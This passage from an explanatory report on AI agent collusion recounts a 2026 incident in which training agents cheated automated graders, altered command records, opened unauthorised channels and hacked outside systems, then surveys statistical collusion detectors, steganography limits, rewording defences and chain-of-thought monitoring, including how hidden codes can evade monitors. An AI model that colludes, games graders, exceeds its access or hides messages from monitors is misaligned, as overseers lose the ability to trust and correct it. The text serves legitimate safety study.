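An overseer who counted only incidents would have missed the change in what the messages contained. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 episodes contain an unauthorised message throughout training. Early on, 19 of the 20 are harmless notes and one passes on an answer. Later, 10 of the 20 pass on answers. The incident rate is 2% both times, but the later behaviour is much more worrying.

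This finding comes from a single training run. OpenAI had also improved its monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour, so it remains unclear whether an ordinary monitor would have noticed the trend at the time. Nor can we infer how much the training contributed compared with the impossible tasks, because the agents that built the July board had both the training and the tasks.

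OpenAI's methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards. Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

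| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board | On-call staff decided that the run did not need to stop |
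| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocked out the package server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after its breach | OpenAI connected the two incidents and disclosed its role the next day |

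None of the security alerts came from a monitor that read the agents' messages. The tools detected a network scan, a failing server and odd credentials, which are signs of a break-in but weak evidence of collusion. The 27 June alert still led the responders to the message board. The alert had flagged a real case, but the responders let it go. They might have decided otherwise if they had known what another team had seen a month before.

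OpenAI's final response was slow compared with how fast the agents acted. The first alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents inside OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

Hugging Face had announced its breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

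OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but an alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had already received one on 27 June. OpenAI has also tightened its rules for responding to alarms.

### Was it secret collusion?

Both groups colluded, because they coordinated in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Whether they did so secretly is harder to say.

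The agents made little effort to disguise their messages. The wiki posts were public, and some usernames included "OpenAI". On the internal board, the agents wrote in terse but recognisable English, and they discussed the cheating openly in their chains of thought.

Although the messages were legible, the investigators struggled to interpret many of them without reading much of the surrounding material. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

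The agents tried to hide how they had obtained their flags. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless it refers to different logs or attempts.

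In their written reasoning, the agents aimed this tampering at the automated scorer, not at people, and often discussed how to get past automated security checks. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents intended to deceive humans. In the clearest case, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to malicious code submitted to Hugging Face. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

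The evidence from the wiki points more towards concealment. Seetharaman and Satter describe messages about avoiding detection, and collusion.wiki reports that agents impersonated the site's moderators and used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Without seeing the agents' chains of thought, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were hiding from OpenAI, the moderators or automatic blocks.

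An overseer can be a system, so agents that together try to mislead an automated scorer about how they got their answers are attempting secret collusion, even if they have no interest in misleading the scorer's owners. Most of what happened on the internal board is better described as open collusion in a place nobody was watching. Although this did not help Hugging Face, it is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives.

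The conclusion that agents rarely meant to deceive people also rests on imperfect evidence. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves in their six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. One of their early searches for deception missed the altered commands entirely.

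The agents' logs were also incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions with the aim of keeping companies willing to invite outside investigators, but they stand by their findings.

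### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection, but it did not disclose the wiki until others had. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that efforts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

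Some people at OpenAI may have known much earlier. collusion.wiki found that internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped posting, and that 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The visits do not show who at OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI could settle the question, but *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the company's public statement did not say when it learned of the wiki.

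Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces that statement in full. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier publications. It argued that the Hugging Face case was different because the agents had caused a security breach at another company. OpenAI also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

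The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts part of this defence. OpenAI has signed a European Union code of practice that requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and other serious harm within fifteen. A dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fall into either category, and reports under the code go to regulators, not the public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

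US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September asking for a list of every site its agents had used to coordinate. He also criticised OpenAI for giving the outside investigators data on only a single week. The investigation did cover a narrow period. OpenAI set the dates at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from the last week of that period. The investigation left out the training runs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Within those dates, OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the letter suggests, inviting them back twice and increasing the number of transcripts from about 80 to about 1,300.

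The letter also describes agents planning to sacrifice themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. The investigators' report, which Blumenthal cites for this, describes agents that risked their own tasks to learn about the scorer.

OpenAI's comparison with its earlier disclosures is not very convincing. The agents had filled someone else's website with thousands of posts, and its moderators had to clean up after them. Publication was also useful, because within five days of seeing the wiki's contents, volunteers had found about ten more sites.

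## What a collusion detector has to decide

A collusion detector has to decide whether some coalition within a group of agents is colluding. The overseer doesn't know who would be in the coalition or when the collusion would have started. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that nobody colludes and the alternative is that some coalition has been colluding since some moment.

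Researchers define the alternative hypothesis slightly differently. Mohsin and Rahman count anything from a single deceptive agent to all agents but one, whereas Rose and colleagues require at least two colluders and allow the whole group to collude. Under both definitions, the detector only has to establish that collusion occurred. Identifying the colluders is a separate problem, and a detector can correctly report collusion while naming the wrong agents.

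The null hypothesis covers many kinds of honest behaviour, including coordinating in private and refusing an invitation to collude, so an overall false-alarm rate is easy to misread. Suppose 90% of honest episodes are ordinary discussions and 10% involve private coordination. A detector that flags none of the ordinary discussions and one in ten of the others has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, but its rate for honest private coordination is 10%. Rose and colleagues' formal definition is stricter because the limit on false alarms must hold for every kind of honest behaviour under the null hypothesis.

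### What the monitor can see and do

Motwani and colleagues describe monitors that only read messages and active ones that insert messages of their own. A monitor with access to an agent's internal state can also simulate what the agent would do, and the most powerful kind can change that state.

By intervening, a monitor can get evidence that it cannot get from reading messages alone. If D repeats B's doubt about the first applicant, a passive monitor cannot tell whether B persuaded D or the two agreed on it beforehand. An active monitor could insert a good answer to the doubt and see whether D drops it. The result would still be ambiguous, because honest agents can be stubborn too, and the test would interfere with a real hiring decision.

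Many monitors cannot read every message. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor reads internal states but has no access to the private channel or the agents' instructions. The security tools that flagged OpenAI's agents in 2026 did not read any messages.

Rose and colleagues handle this variety by treating each source of information as a sensor. In their experiments, every agent has one sensor, which turns what it observes into a suspicion score. The detector then combines the scores into one decision about the group, and the best way to combine them depends on who is colluding.

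### Counting the possible coalitions

A group of *n* agents has 2^*n* subsets, of which 2^*n* − *n* − 1 contain at least two agents and are therefore possible coalitions. The five-agent hiring committee has 26, a group of 10 agents has 1,013, and a group of 20 has 1,048,555. The starting time is also unknown, so each count must be multiplied by the number of rounds in which a coalition could form. For 10 agents and four such rounds, that gives 4,052 possibilities.

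When a detector checks many possible coalitions, each one is another chance for an honest group to look guilty. Among a million coalitions, the best evidence against any one of them will usually look fairly strong even if all are innocent, so the detector needs a higher threshold than it would for one known group of suspects.

### Likelihood ratios

The standard measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed scores if a particular coalition is colluding, divided by their probability if nobody is. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and collusion raises an agent's average score by 2. A score of 3 is then about 55 times as likely from a colluder as from an honest agent, while a score of 1 is equally likely from either.

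If the scores are independent, the detector multiplies the ratios of the coalition's members. For a coalition of *k* agents whose scores add up to *x*, when collusion raises each score by *μ*, this gives

*L* = exp(*μx* − *kμ*²/2)

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that when there is only one alternative to consider, no test with the same false-alarm rate has higher recall than one that thresholds this ratio. An overseer who suspected B and D and nobody else could stop there. With several possible coalitions, each has its own ratio. Here are the ratios for three agents with scores of 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.5 for D:

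| Possible coalition | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.7 |
| A and D | 0.4 |
| B and D | 54.6 |
| A, B and D | 7.4 |

The generalised likelihood ratio uses the best-fitting group, here B and D, which gives 54.6. When the signal's strength is also unknown, it uses the best-fitting strength too. The alternative is to average over the groups, which gives 16.3 if all four count equally. Each statistic needs its own threshold, so the smaller value does not imply that the average is less sensitive.

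Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010) note in *On combinatorial testing problems* that if the guilty group is drawn at random, flagging collusion when the average ratio exceeds 1 gives the smallest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. But this depends on weighting each group by how likely it is to be the guilty one, and equal weights favor mid-sized groups. Among ten agents, about two thirds of the 1,013 possible coalitions have four, five or six members, and only 45 are pairs. Among twenty agents, fewer than one coalition in 5,000 is a pair. An overseer who thinks small conspiracies are the most likely should give them much more weight than equal weighting does.

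### Why no single test is best

Suppose an overseer watches ten agents and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. Honest scores are again independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One detector raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds 3.09. Each honest agent scores above that about once in a thousand episodes, so a group of ten triggers a false alarm about once in a hundred. The other detector raises an alarm if the ten scores sum to more than 7.36, which also happens 1% of the time with honest groups.

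| Who colludes | Recall of the highest score | Recall of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, scores raised by 2 | 26% | 14% |
| All ten agents, scores raised by 1 | 17% | 80% |

The sum is bad at detecting the colluding pair because it includes the noise from eight honest agents. An honest group's total has a standard deviation of 3.16, and the pair adds only 4 to it. When all ten agents collude, they add 10, which is easy to detect even though hardly any of them stands out individually.

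An overseer who knew which two agents to watch could add up just their scores and catch 69% of the collusion. If the overseer knew only that the coalition was a pair, adding the two highest scores would catch about a third.

A uniformly most powerful test would have the highest possible recall against every coalition. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for collusion and think one is unlikely to exist. In this simplified example none can exist, because the best test against B and D adds up their two scores, the best test against A and C adds up theirs, and no single test can match both. Choosing a detector therefore means guessing how large the coalition is and how far its members stand out. This is consistent with Rose and colleagues' experiments, in which no single statistic performed best on every model and task.

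Some coalitions raise their members' scores too little for any test to detect them reliably. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove that if a pair's scores rise by less than about 0.76, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 50%, even if the overseer knows which pair to suspect. The limit is about 0.95 when the pair could be any two of ten agents, and about 1.76 for any two of a thousand. Scores must rise by more than these limits for an alarm to be usable. Still, it is mildly encouraging that the limit less than doubles as the number of possible pairs grows from 45 to almost half a million.

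The assumption that honest scores are independent is more worrying. Agents in a discussion read the same files and respond to each other, so their scores will tend to rise and fall together. If each pair of honest agents' scores had a correlation of only 0.2, the sum would pass 7.36 in about 8% of honest groups instead of 1%. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that independence will not generally hold. An overseer would do better to set the threshold using real honest episodes than to trust the formula.

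### Searching for a group of unknown size

Public health officials face a similar problem when they look for disease outbreaks. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) gives the example of a 20% rise in fever cases at three local hospitals, which may be too small to notice at any one hospital and may disappear in the citywide total. A scan statistic scores many possible groups of locations and reports the one with the highest score. *Spatial disease clusters* (1995) applied an early version to leukaemia cases in upstate New York, looking for clusters of any size anywhere in the region.

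Checking every group soon becomes impossible, but many scoring rules make it unnecessary. Suppose the rule depends only on a group's size and the sum of its members' scores, and a higher sum is always better. Then the best group of any given size is made up of the highest-scoring agents, because swapping one of them for anyone else would not raise the sum. The detector can therefore sort the agents by score and check only the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. Neill's *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection* reports that this method finds the highest-scoring set among 97 postal areas in about 40 milliseconds, where an exhaustive search would take around 10^20 years.

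Mohsin and Rahman adapted this method to agents. One of their statistics takes the difference between the average score inside a group and the average outside it, and adjusts for the size of both:

*S* = (average inside − average outside) / √(1/number inside + 1/number outside)

Suppose the hiring committee's scores are 2.6 for B, 2.2 for D, 0.4 for A, 0.1 for C and −0.3 for E:

| Group checked | Average inside | Average outside | *S* |
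|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.60 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| B, D | 2.40 | 0.07 | 2.56 |
| B, D, A | 1.73 | −0.10 | 2.01 |
| B, D, A, C | 1.33 | −0.30 | 1.45 |

The detector compares 2.56 with its threshold and, if it raises an alarm, identifies B and D as the coalition. It does not need the coalition's size as an input.

This statistic needs honest agents for comparison. If collusion raised all ten agents' scores by 1, the differences between them would stay the same, and the detector would flag the group no more often than an honest one. Mohsin and Rahman exclude that case by assuming that at least one agent is honest, which an overseer might not want to assume. Their other scan statistic instead compares each agent with a fixed description of honest behaviour and adds up the evidence from the agents that look more like colluders than honest agents. It can detect a shift across the whole group, but it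 depends more on that description being accurate.

Sorting works only if each agent has its own score. Sometimes no agent looks odd alone, and the evidence is in the links between agents, such as how often two of them make the same unusual argument. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies signals that appear on every link within a hidden group. Its results suggest that an exhaustive search can detect some signals that no fast method can, although this depends on an unproven conjecture.

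For ten or twenty agents this hardly matters, because a computer can check a million groups. OpenAI's message board had about 1,200 agents, and the number of possible coalitions among them has 362 digits. Ignoring constant factors, an exhaustive search can find a coalition of 20 among 1,200 agents if each link stands out by about 0.22 standard deviations, while the known fast methods need about 1. For a coalition of 100, the thresholds are 0.10 for exhaustive search and 0.12 for the fast methods. A large conspiracy shows up in the average over all links, so the hard cases are small groups hidden among many agents.

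### Raising an alarm while the agents are still working

To stop a coalition before it acts, an overseer has to check repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every round, and each round brought independent evidence, 3.9% of honest groups would trigger an alarm within four rounds and 63% within a hundred.

Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the detector multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive rounds. If the ratios are 5, 0.8, 6 and 5, the product goes from 5 to 4 to 24 to 120. To keep the false-alarm rate below 1%, the detector raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100, which happens here in round four.

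With a threshold of 100, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest group is at most 1%, however many rounds there are. In an honest group, the product has an expected value of 1 after every round. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 100 or more at most 1% of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. Ville's inequality extends this 1% limit to the highest value the product ever reaches.

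Rose and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail when the coalition is unknown. It does fail for the generalised likelihood ratio, because choosing the best-fitting group after seeing the scores pushes the ratio's expected value above 1. Averaging the likelihood ratios over groups with fixed weights preserves the guarantee if the overseer knows how honest scores behave, because each ratio then has an expected value of 1 and so does their average.

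They also give a method for detectors that produce no likelihood ratio, which converts each round's result into a multiplier based on how rarely an honest group would look that suspicious. A result that only 1% of honest groups would reach becomes a multiplier of about 4.5. It takes four such rounds to pass 100, whereas a single test planned in advance would have raised the alarm after one. The method is slower because it allows a check after every round, and a fast-moving coalition could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

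When every discussion has the same length, the threshold can be set more simply. Mohsin and Rahman record the highest risk value in each honest episode and set the threshold so that only 1% of honest episodes exceed it. With 99 honest episodes, the threshold is the highest of these values. This works only while new honest episodes resemble the old ones. In their experiments, even after just rewording the agents' instructions, the 1% limit no longer held.

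Wald's test is slow to detect collusion that starts after agents have run honestly for days or weeks. If B and D behave honestly for a month, Wald's product falls close to zero, and it has to climb all the way back when they start to collude. Change detection deals with this by considering every possible starting time for the collusion, so that old honest behaviour cannot cancel out new evidence. Such a detector will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so statisticians judge it by the average time until a false alarm and by how long it takes to detect a real change.

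Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, study a very similar problem, in which an unknown subset of many data streams changes at an unknown time and by an unknown amount. They call it "clearly impossible" for one rule to be fastest in every case. Their own rule is a compromise between using the highest score and using the sum of all scores. It assumes that some fraction of the streams is affected, and it shrinks weak evidence much more than strong evidence. Ten agents with log-likelihood ratios of 0.5 have the same sum as one agent with a ratio of 5, but if the assumed fraction is 10%, the rule gives the ten agents a total of 0.63 and the one agent 2.76.

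The same choice arises when combining an agent's scores over time. Rose and colleagues point out that an agent that colludes rarely but conspicuously is easiest to catch by its highest score so far, while an agent that colludes constantly but faintly is easiest to catch by its total score.

These methods also assume that the sensors' readings are honest, although a colluding agent writes the messages that a text-based sensor scores. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) presents detection rules that still work when an adversary controls some of the sensors, but the user must specify in advance the maximum number that could be compromised. An overseer of AI agents would therefore have to set a limit on the coalition's size before knowing whether a coalition exists.

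## Detecting collusion from what agents write

A monitor that reads agents' messages can catch collusion fairly easily when the agents discuss it openly, as OpenAI's agents did on their internal board. Reading helps much less when agents hide the incriminating part inside ordinary text or made their agreement elsewhere. In the hiring committee, D's remark that B's doubt is persuasive contains no trace of their pact. At most, a monitor could notice that B and D write slightly differently from honest members, and a difference that small limits how much it can learn.

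### A limit on every detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the task of Simmons's prison warden as a hypothesis test. The warden reads a message and decides whether it came from a source of ordinary messages or a source of messages with hidden content. Cachin measured how far apart the two sources are by their relative entropy:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

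Here *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the ordinary source and the other source, respectively, produce message *x*, and the sum runs over all possible messages. *D* is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it measures how much evidence an ordinary message gives, on average, about where it came from. Suppose honest committee members mention an applicant's references in 50% of their messages and colluders do so in 56%, and their messages are otherwise alike. Then *D* is about 0.01 bits per message.

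A monitor reduces everything it has read to one verdict, alarm or no alarm, and this reduction cannot create evidence that the messages did not contain. Cachin derives a bound from that fact. For a monitor with false-alarm rate *α* and miss rate *β* (one minus recall) that reads *n* independent messages,

*α* log₂(*α* / (1 − *β*)) + (1 − *α*) log₂((1 − *α*) / *β*) ≤ *nD*

With 1% false alarms and 50% recall, the left side comes to 0.919 bits. At 0.01 bits per message, the monitor therefore needs at least 92 messages. The minimum rises quickly with the recall the overseer wants:

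| Relative entropy per message | 50% recall | 90% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 10 messages | 33 | 65 |
| 0.01 bits | 92 | 321 | 650 |
| 0.001 bits | 920 | 3,210 | 6,497 |

A real monitor may need far more messages than the minimum. If the only clue is how often an agent mentions references, the best possible test is to count the mentions, which takes nearly 400 messages to reach 50% recall.

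B and D send eight messages between them in four rounds. At 0.01 bits each, no monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch more than about 8% of such pacts. At the same rate, 70,000 messages, roughly what OpenAI's internal board held, would add up to 700 bits, which is far more than a monitor needs. A coalition that hides its messages well is therefore safest when it has little to say. (Messages that reply to each other aren't independent, so for a real discussion the overseer would need the relative entropy of the whole conversation.)

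If *D* is zero, the two sources are identical and the monitor can do no better than guess. A monitor that flags 1% of honest conversations will also flag 1% of collusive ones. Motwani and colleagues note that methods with this property already exist for text generated by language models. These methods require a secret shared by the sender and receiver, and calculations that GPT-4 mostly could not do unaided in 2024.

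### The missing reference

The bound assumes that everyone knows what ordinary messages look like. Cachin warned that the model is only as good as its description of real data. A string of random characters counts as perfectly hidden if ordinary messages are random too, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random characters.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody has a suitable reference for the reasoning that language models write. To collect innocent examples, an overseer would already have to know which samples hide something. What counts as normal also varies between models and training methods. The problem is milder for a hiring committee, because the company can run committees for comparison whose agents have no reason to collude. Even then, a change in instructions can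 shift honest behaviour enough to make the detection threshold unreliable, as it did in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments.

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers instead of two kinds of text. One is the suspected receiver, and the other is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The overseer gives both the same message and measures how much it improves each one's performance on a task. If it helps the receiver more, the message probably contains something that only the receiver can use.

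Suppose the overseer suspects that B's message tells D which of two applicants to back. Without the message, D and the trusted model each guess correctly half the time. With it, D is right 90% of the time and the trusted model 60%. D gains 40 percentage points and the trusted model gains 10. The "steganographic gap" is the difference between these gains, 30 points.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to track a series of coin flips while writing their reasoning in codewords. Reading that reasoning raised accuracy by 52 points for a model that knew all the codewords and by 37 points for one that knew half of them. A trusted model that knew none lost 92% of the benefit, but the gap narrowed when it had more time to reason, because it worked out some of the codewords.

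This method needs no reference text, and in principle it works even when *D* is zero. But the overseer must be able to replay the message safely, choose the right task, and see the effect soon. A message about what to do next month would pass, and a message might also pass if the receiver recognised the test and pretended not to understand. The gap also misses harmful signals that anyone can read. When a model's loan summaries revealed applicants' nationality through their tone, the gap was zero because the trusted model could use the tone just as well.

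### What rewording leaves behind

An overseer can also have another model reword each message before passing it on. This destroys signals that depend on exact phrasing, but agents can still hide information in what they choose to say. Motwani and colleagues describe a model as picking a meaning first and then the words for it. An ideal rewording tool keeps the meaning and picks the words afresh. The hidden information that gets through is then at most the semantic entropy, the amount of choice, in bits, that the agent had over its meaning.

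If B is equally likely to raise any of eight doubts, the semantic entropy is 3 bits. Four such messages could carry at most 12 bits, enough to pick one of 4,096 options. If the files make one doubt the obvious choice, so that an honest agent would raise it 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.56 bits per message. An overseer can therefore shrink the hidden channel by leaving agents less to decide, but taking this too far would make them much less useful.

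The theorem sets an upper limit that Motwani and colleagues expect agents never to reach in practice, because the same words can have several meanings and methods of hiding information are imperfect. An overseer could remove more hidden information by changing the meaning of a message as well as its wording, but would have to understand the task well enough not to spoil it. For instance, an agent might report its tasks in an unusual order because of an outside event that the overseer cannot see.

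Anwar and colleagues tested rewording on simulated loan applications. They trained a model to write summaries that secretly signalled each applicant's nationality, and to decide the applications from the summaries. Nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicants' finances alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. Before rewording, the model was right every time with all six kinds of signal. They then reworded 1,000 summaries for each kind, once lightly and once heavily:

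| Where the signal was | Accuracy after light rewording | Accuracy after heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Word choice or sentence structure | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Heavy rewording removed much of the signal in the formatting and wording but barely affected signals in the meaning, and it garbled some financial details. Anwar and colleagues chose these signals themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would invent similar ones.

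Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues found in *Who Else Is In?* (2026) that agents can recognise partners willing to collude through public remarks too vague for a monitor to flag confidently.

### Why training may not remove hidden messages

Motwani and colleagues argue that training agents never to send hidden messages is generally intractable if the agents' shared knowledge is very large or the trainer doesn't know what it contains.

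Penalising any statistical link between what an agent writes and the secret it might leak can fail, because the link can be invisible to anyone who lacks the partner's knowledge. If the secret is one bit, such as which of two applicants to back, an outsider might learn 0 bits from B's messages while D, who knows how to read them, learns the full bit. Training that reduces what the outsider can learn to zero would not stop this leak.

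To penalise what D learns, the trainer has to work out what B and D both know. If they share a secret string of 20 bits, there are about a million possibilities, and every extra bit doubles the number. Copies of one model share a great deal of knowledge that they could use to build a code. Even a trainer who knew everything the agents shared could fail if they used public-key cryptography, in which only the receiver holds the key that decrypts the messages.

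This is a worst-case argument, and it seems to me that people could easily read too much into it.

The proof applies to agents that already have a good way of hiding messages, and to training that looks only at what they write. It concerns the information an agent leaks, so it leaves open whether developers could make agents unwilling to collude. Motwani and colleagues expect that to be hard too, but do not prove it.

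### How well models hide messages

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that two copies of GPT-4 that could not consult each other settled on the same simple code about 56% of the time and the same complex one about 16% of the time. In a group test, GPT-4 agents managed about 26% of the time to coordinate through hidden messages without the overseer noticing. The researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security would probably contain the models of that period.

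In one case study, GPT-4 also used this ability. It held insider information that its instructions told it not to share, and it refused every direct request. Once it had a code that the overseer supposedly did not know, it passed the information on.

By 2025, commercial models were better at hiding messages when asked to. *The steganographic potentials of language models* reports that they reached up to 65% accuracy with 24-bit messages, most of which went undetected. A 24-bit message can specify one of almost 17 million options. Openly available models trained for the task reached up to 60%, but with 4-bit messages, which can specify only one of 16. The tests differ too much from the 2024 ones to compare the percentages directly.

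Such tests usually count a success when the receiving model recovers the message. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that this can mislead in both directions. They had three smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write 7,200 responses with hidden messages. A program then checked each text independently of the receiving model. In 168 cases, the program found a message that the receiver had missed, so the usual test would have counted the receiver's failure as the sender's.

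Receivers can also get credit for letters they guessed. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini reported the original message 44 times and the new one 4 times. When they replaced the whole message in 49 texts, it reported the new one 48 times. Gemini evidently did read the texts, but it may have guessed some letters from context.

The program also found 706 texts that contained the message in a form the instructions had not specified, 675 of them written by Gemini. The same checks found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so these matches are unlikely to be due to chance. Tailor and colleagues discovered some of the forms only by looking through the responses, and they may have missed others. An overseer who knew a model's exact instructions could therefore still miss a message by checking only for the form they specified.

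A monitor's success may depend heavily on which model it runs on. On one set of 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, while GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku recovered 1. Claude's main difficulty was knowing where to look. On another set of 72 texts, its score rose from 5 to 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the message. Anwar and colleagues likewise found that trusted models from the same family as the writer seemed able to read some of its coded reasoning. These results favor monitoring agents with a model from their own family, although that model may also share their inclination to collude.

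*StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 18 ways to hide messages in text, finds that training models to use these methods works when the method depends on local choices, such as individual words. This is somewhat reassuring, because heavy rewording is fairly effective against signals in word choice. But the model in the loan experiment learned to signal through meaning with perfect accuracy, so models can learn to send simple messages that way too.

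In most of these tests, researchers told the models to hide something or trained them on examples. But in Mathew and colleagues (2024), hidden signalling arose from training against an overseer. Anwar and colleagues give this result as an example of signalling that can survive rewording.

### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor can learn why an agent sent a message by reading its chain of thought. The first note an agent left on OpenAI's package server in May 2026 contained only a request for a file. The agent had reasoned that another agent in a different environment might have the file, and that a note on the server could reach that agent. This reasoning would have shown a monitor, before the note appeared, that the agent was opening a channel to others.

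After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of episodes, including their chains of thought. It found rare cases of the unauthorised communication described earlier. It also found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident, and that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common in one of those runs. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive automated graders.

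Models that write down their plans to deceive are about as easy to monitor as an overseer could hope for, but only if someone reads what they write. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal coding work and monitored research runs less closely. It has since extended monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

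The company also wants monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert is severe and the on-call staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Developers can ruin this source of evidence by training models against it. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues described earlier, models penalised for what they wrote kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes a similar danger in a small model trained to solve reasoning problems while a simple filter searched its reasoning for banned text. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model learned to substitute other text that served the same purpose.

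OpenAI now plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. If those reward models read the chain of thought, they could teach agents to keep their plans out of it. Monitors would then flag less misbehaviour even though the agents behaved no better.

The laboratories' own evidence on how readable the reasoning remains is limited. OpenAI's description covers the models in the July incident, and later models may differ. Its older o3 model sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues cannot tell whether they were a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code. Odd text is a poor test for hidden codes, because training can produce harmless gibberish and a good code looks normal.

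Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for coded reasoning more directly. It reworded the model's reasoning, then trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original text and another on the reworded text. If both copies perform equally well, the model was probably not relying on a code. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to have reported such a test by April 2026.

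They argue that its results are hard to interpret. Two equal copies could mean that there was no code, that the code survived rewording, or that neither copy learned it. A difference between them could simply mean that rewording had damaged legitimate reasoning. Their loan experiment supports the possibility that a code survives rewording, since light rewording based on Anthropic's own instructions left five of the six signals largely intact.

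Hiding reasoning is difficult, which is a better reason to expect it to be readable for now. Karpov's *NEST* (2026) explains that a model must work out an intermediate result while embedding it in a coherent answer to an unrelated question. Studies that Anwar and colleagues cite found that models can reason in simple codes when told to, but do worse as the task becomes more complex. An agent that needs to think hard about how to collude may therefore have to do some of that thinking in plain language.

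## Detecting collusion from what agents do

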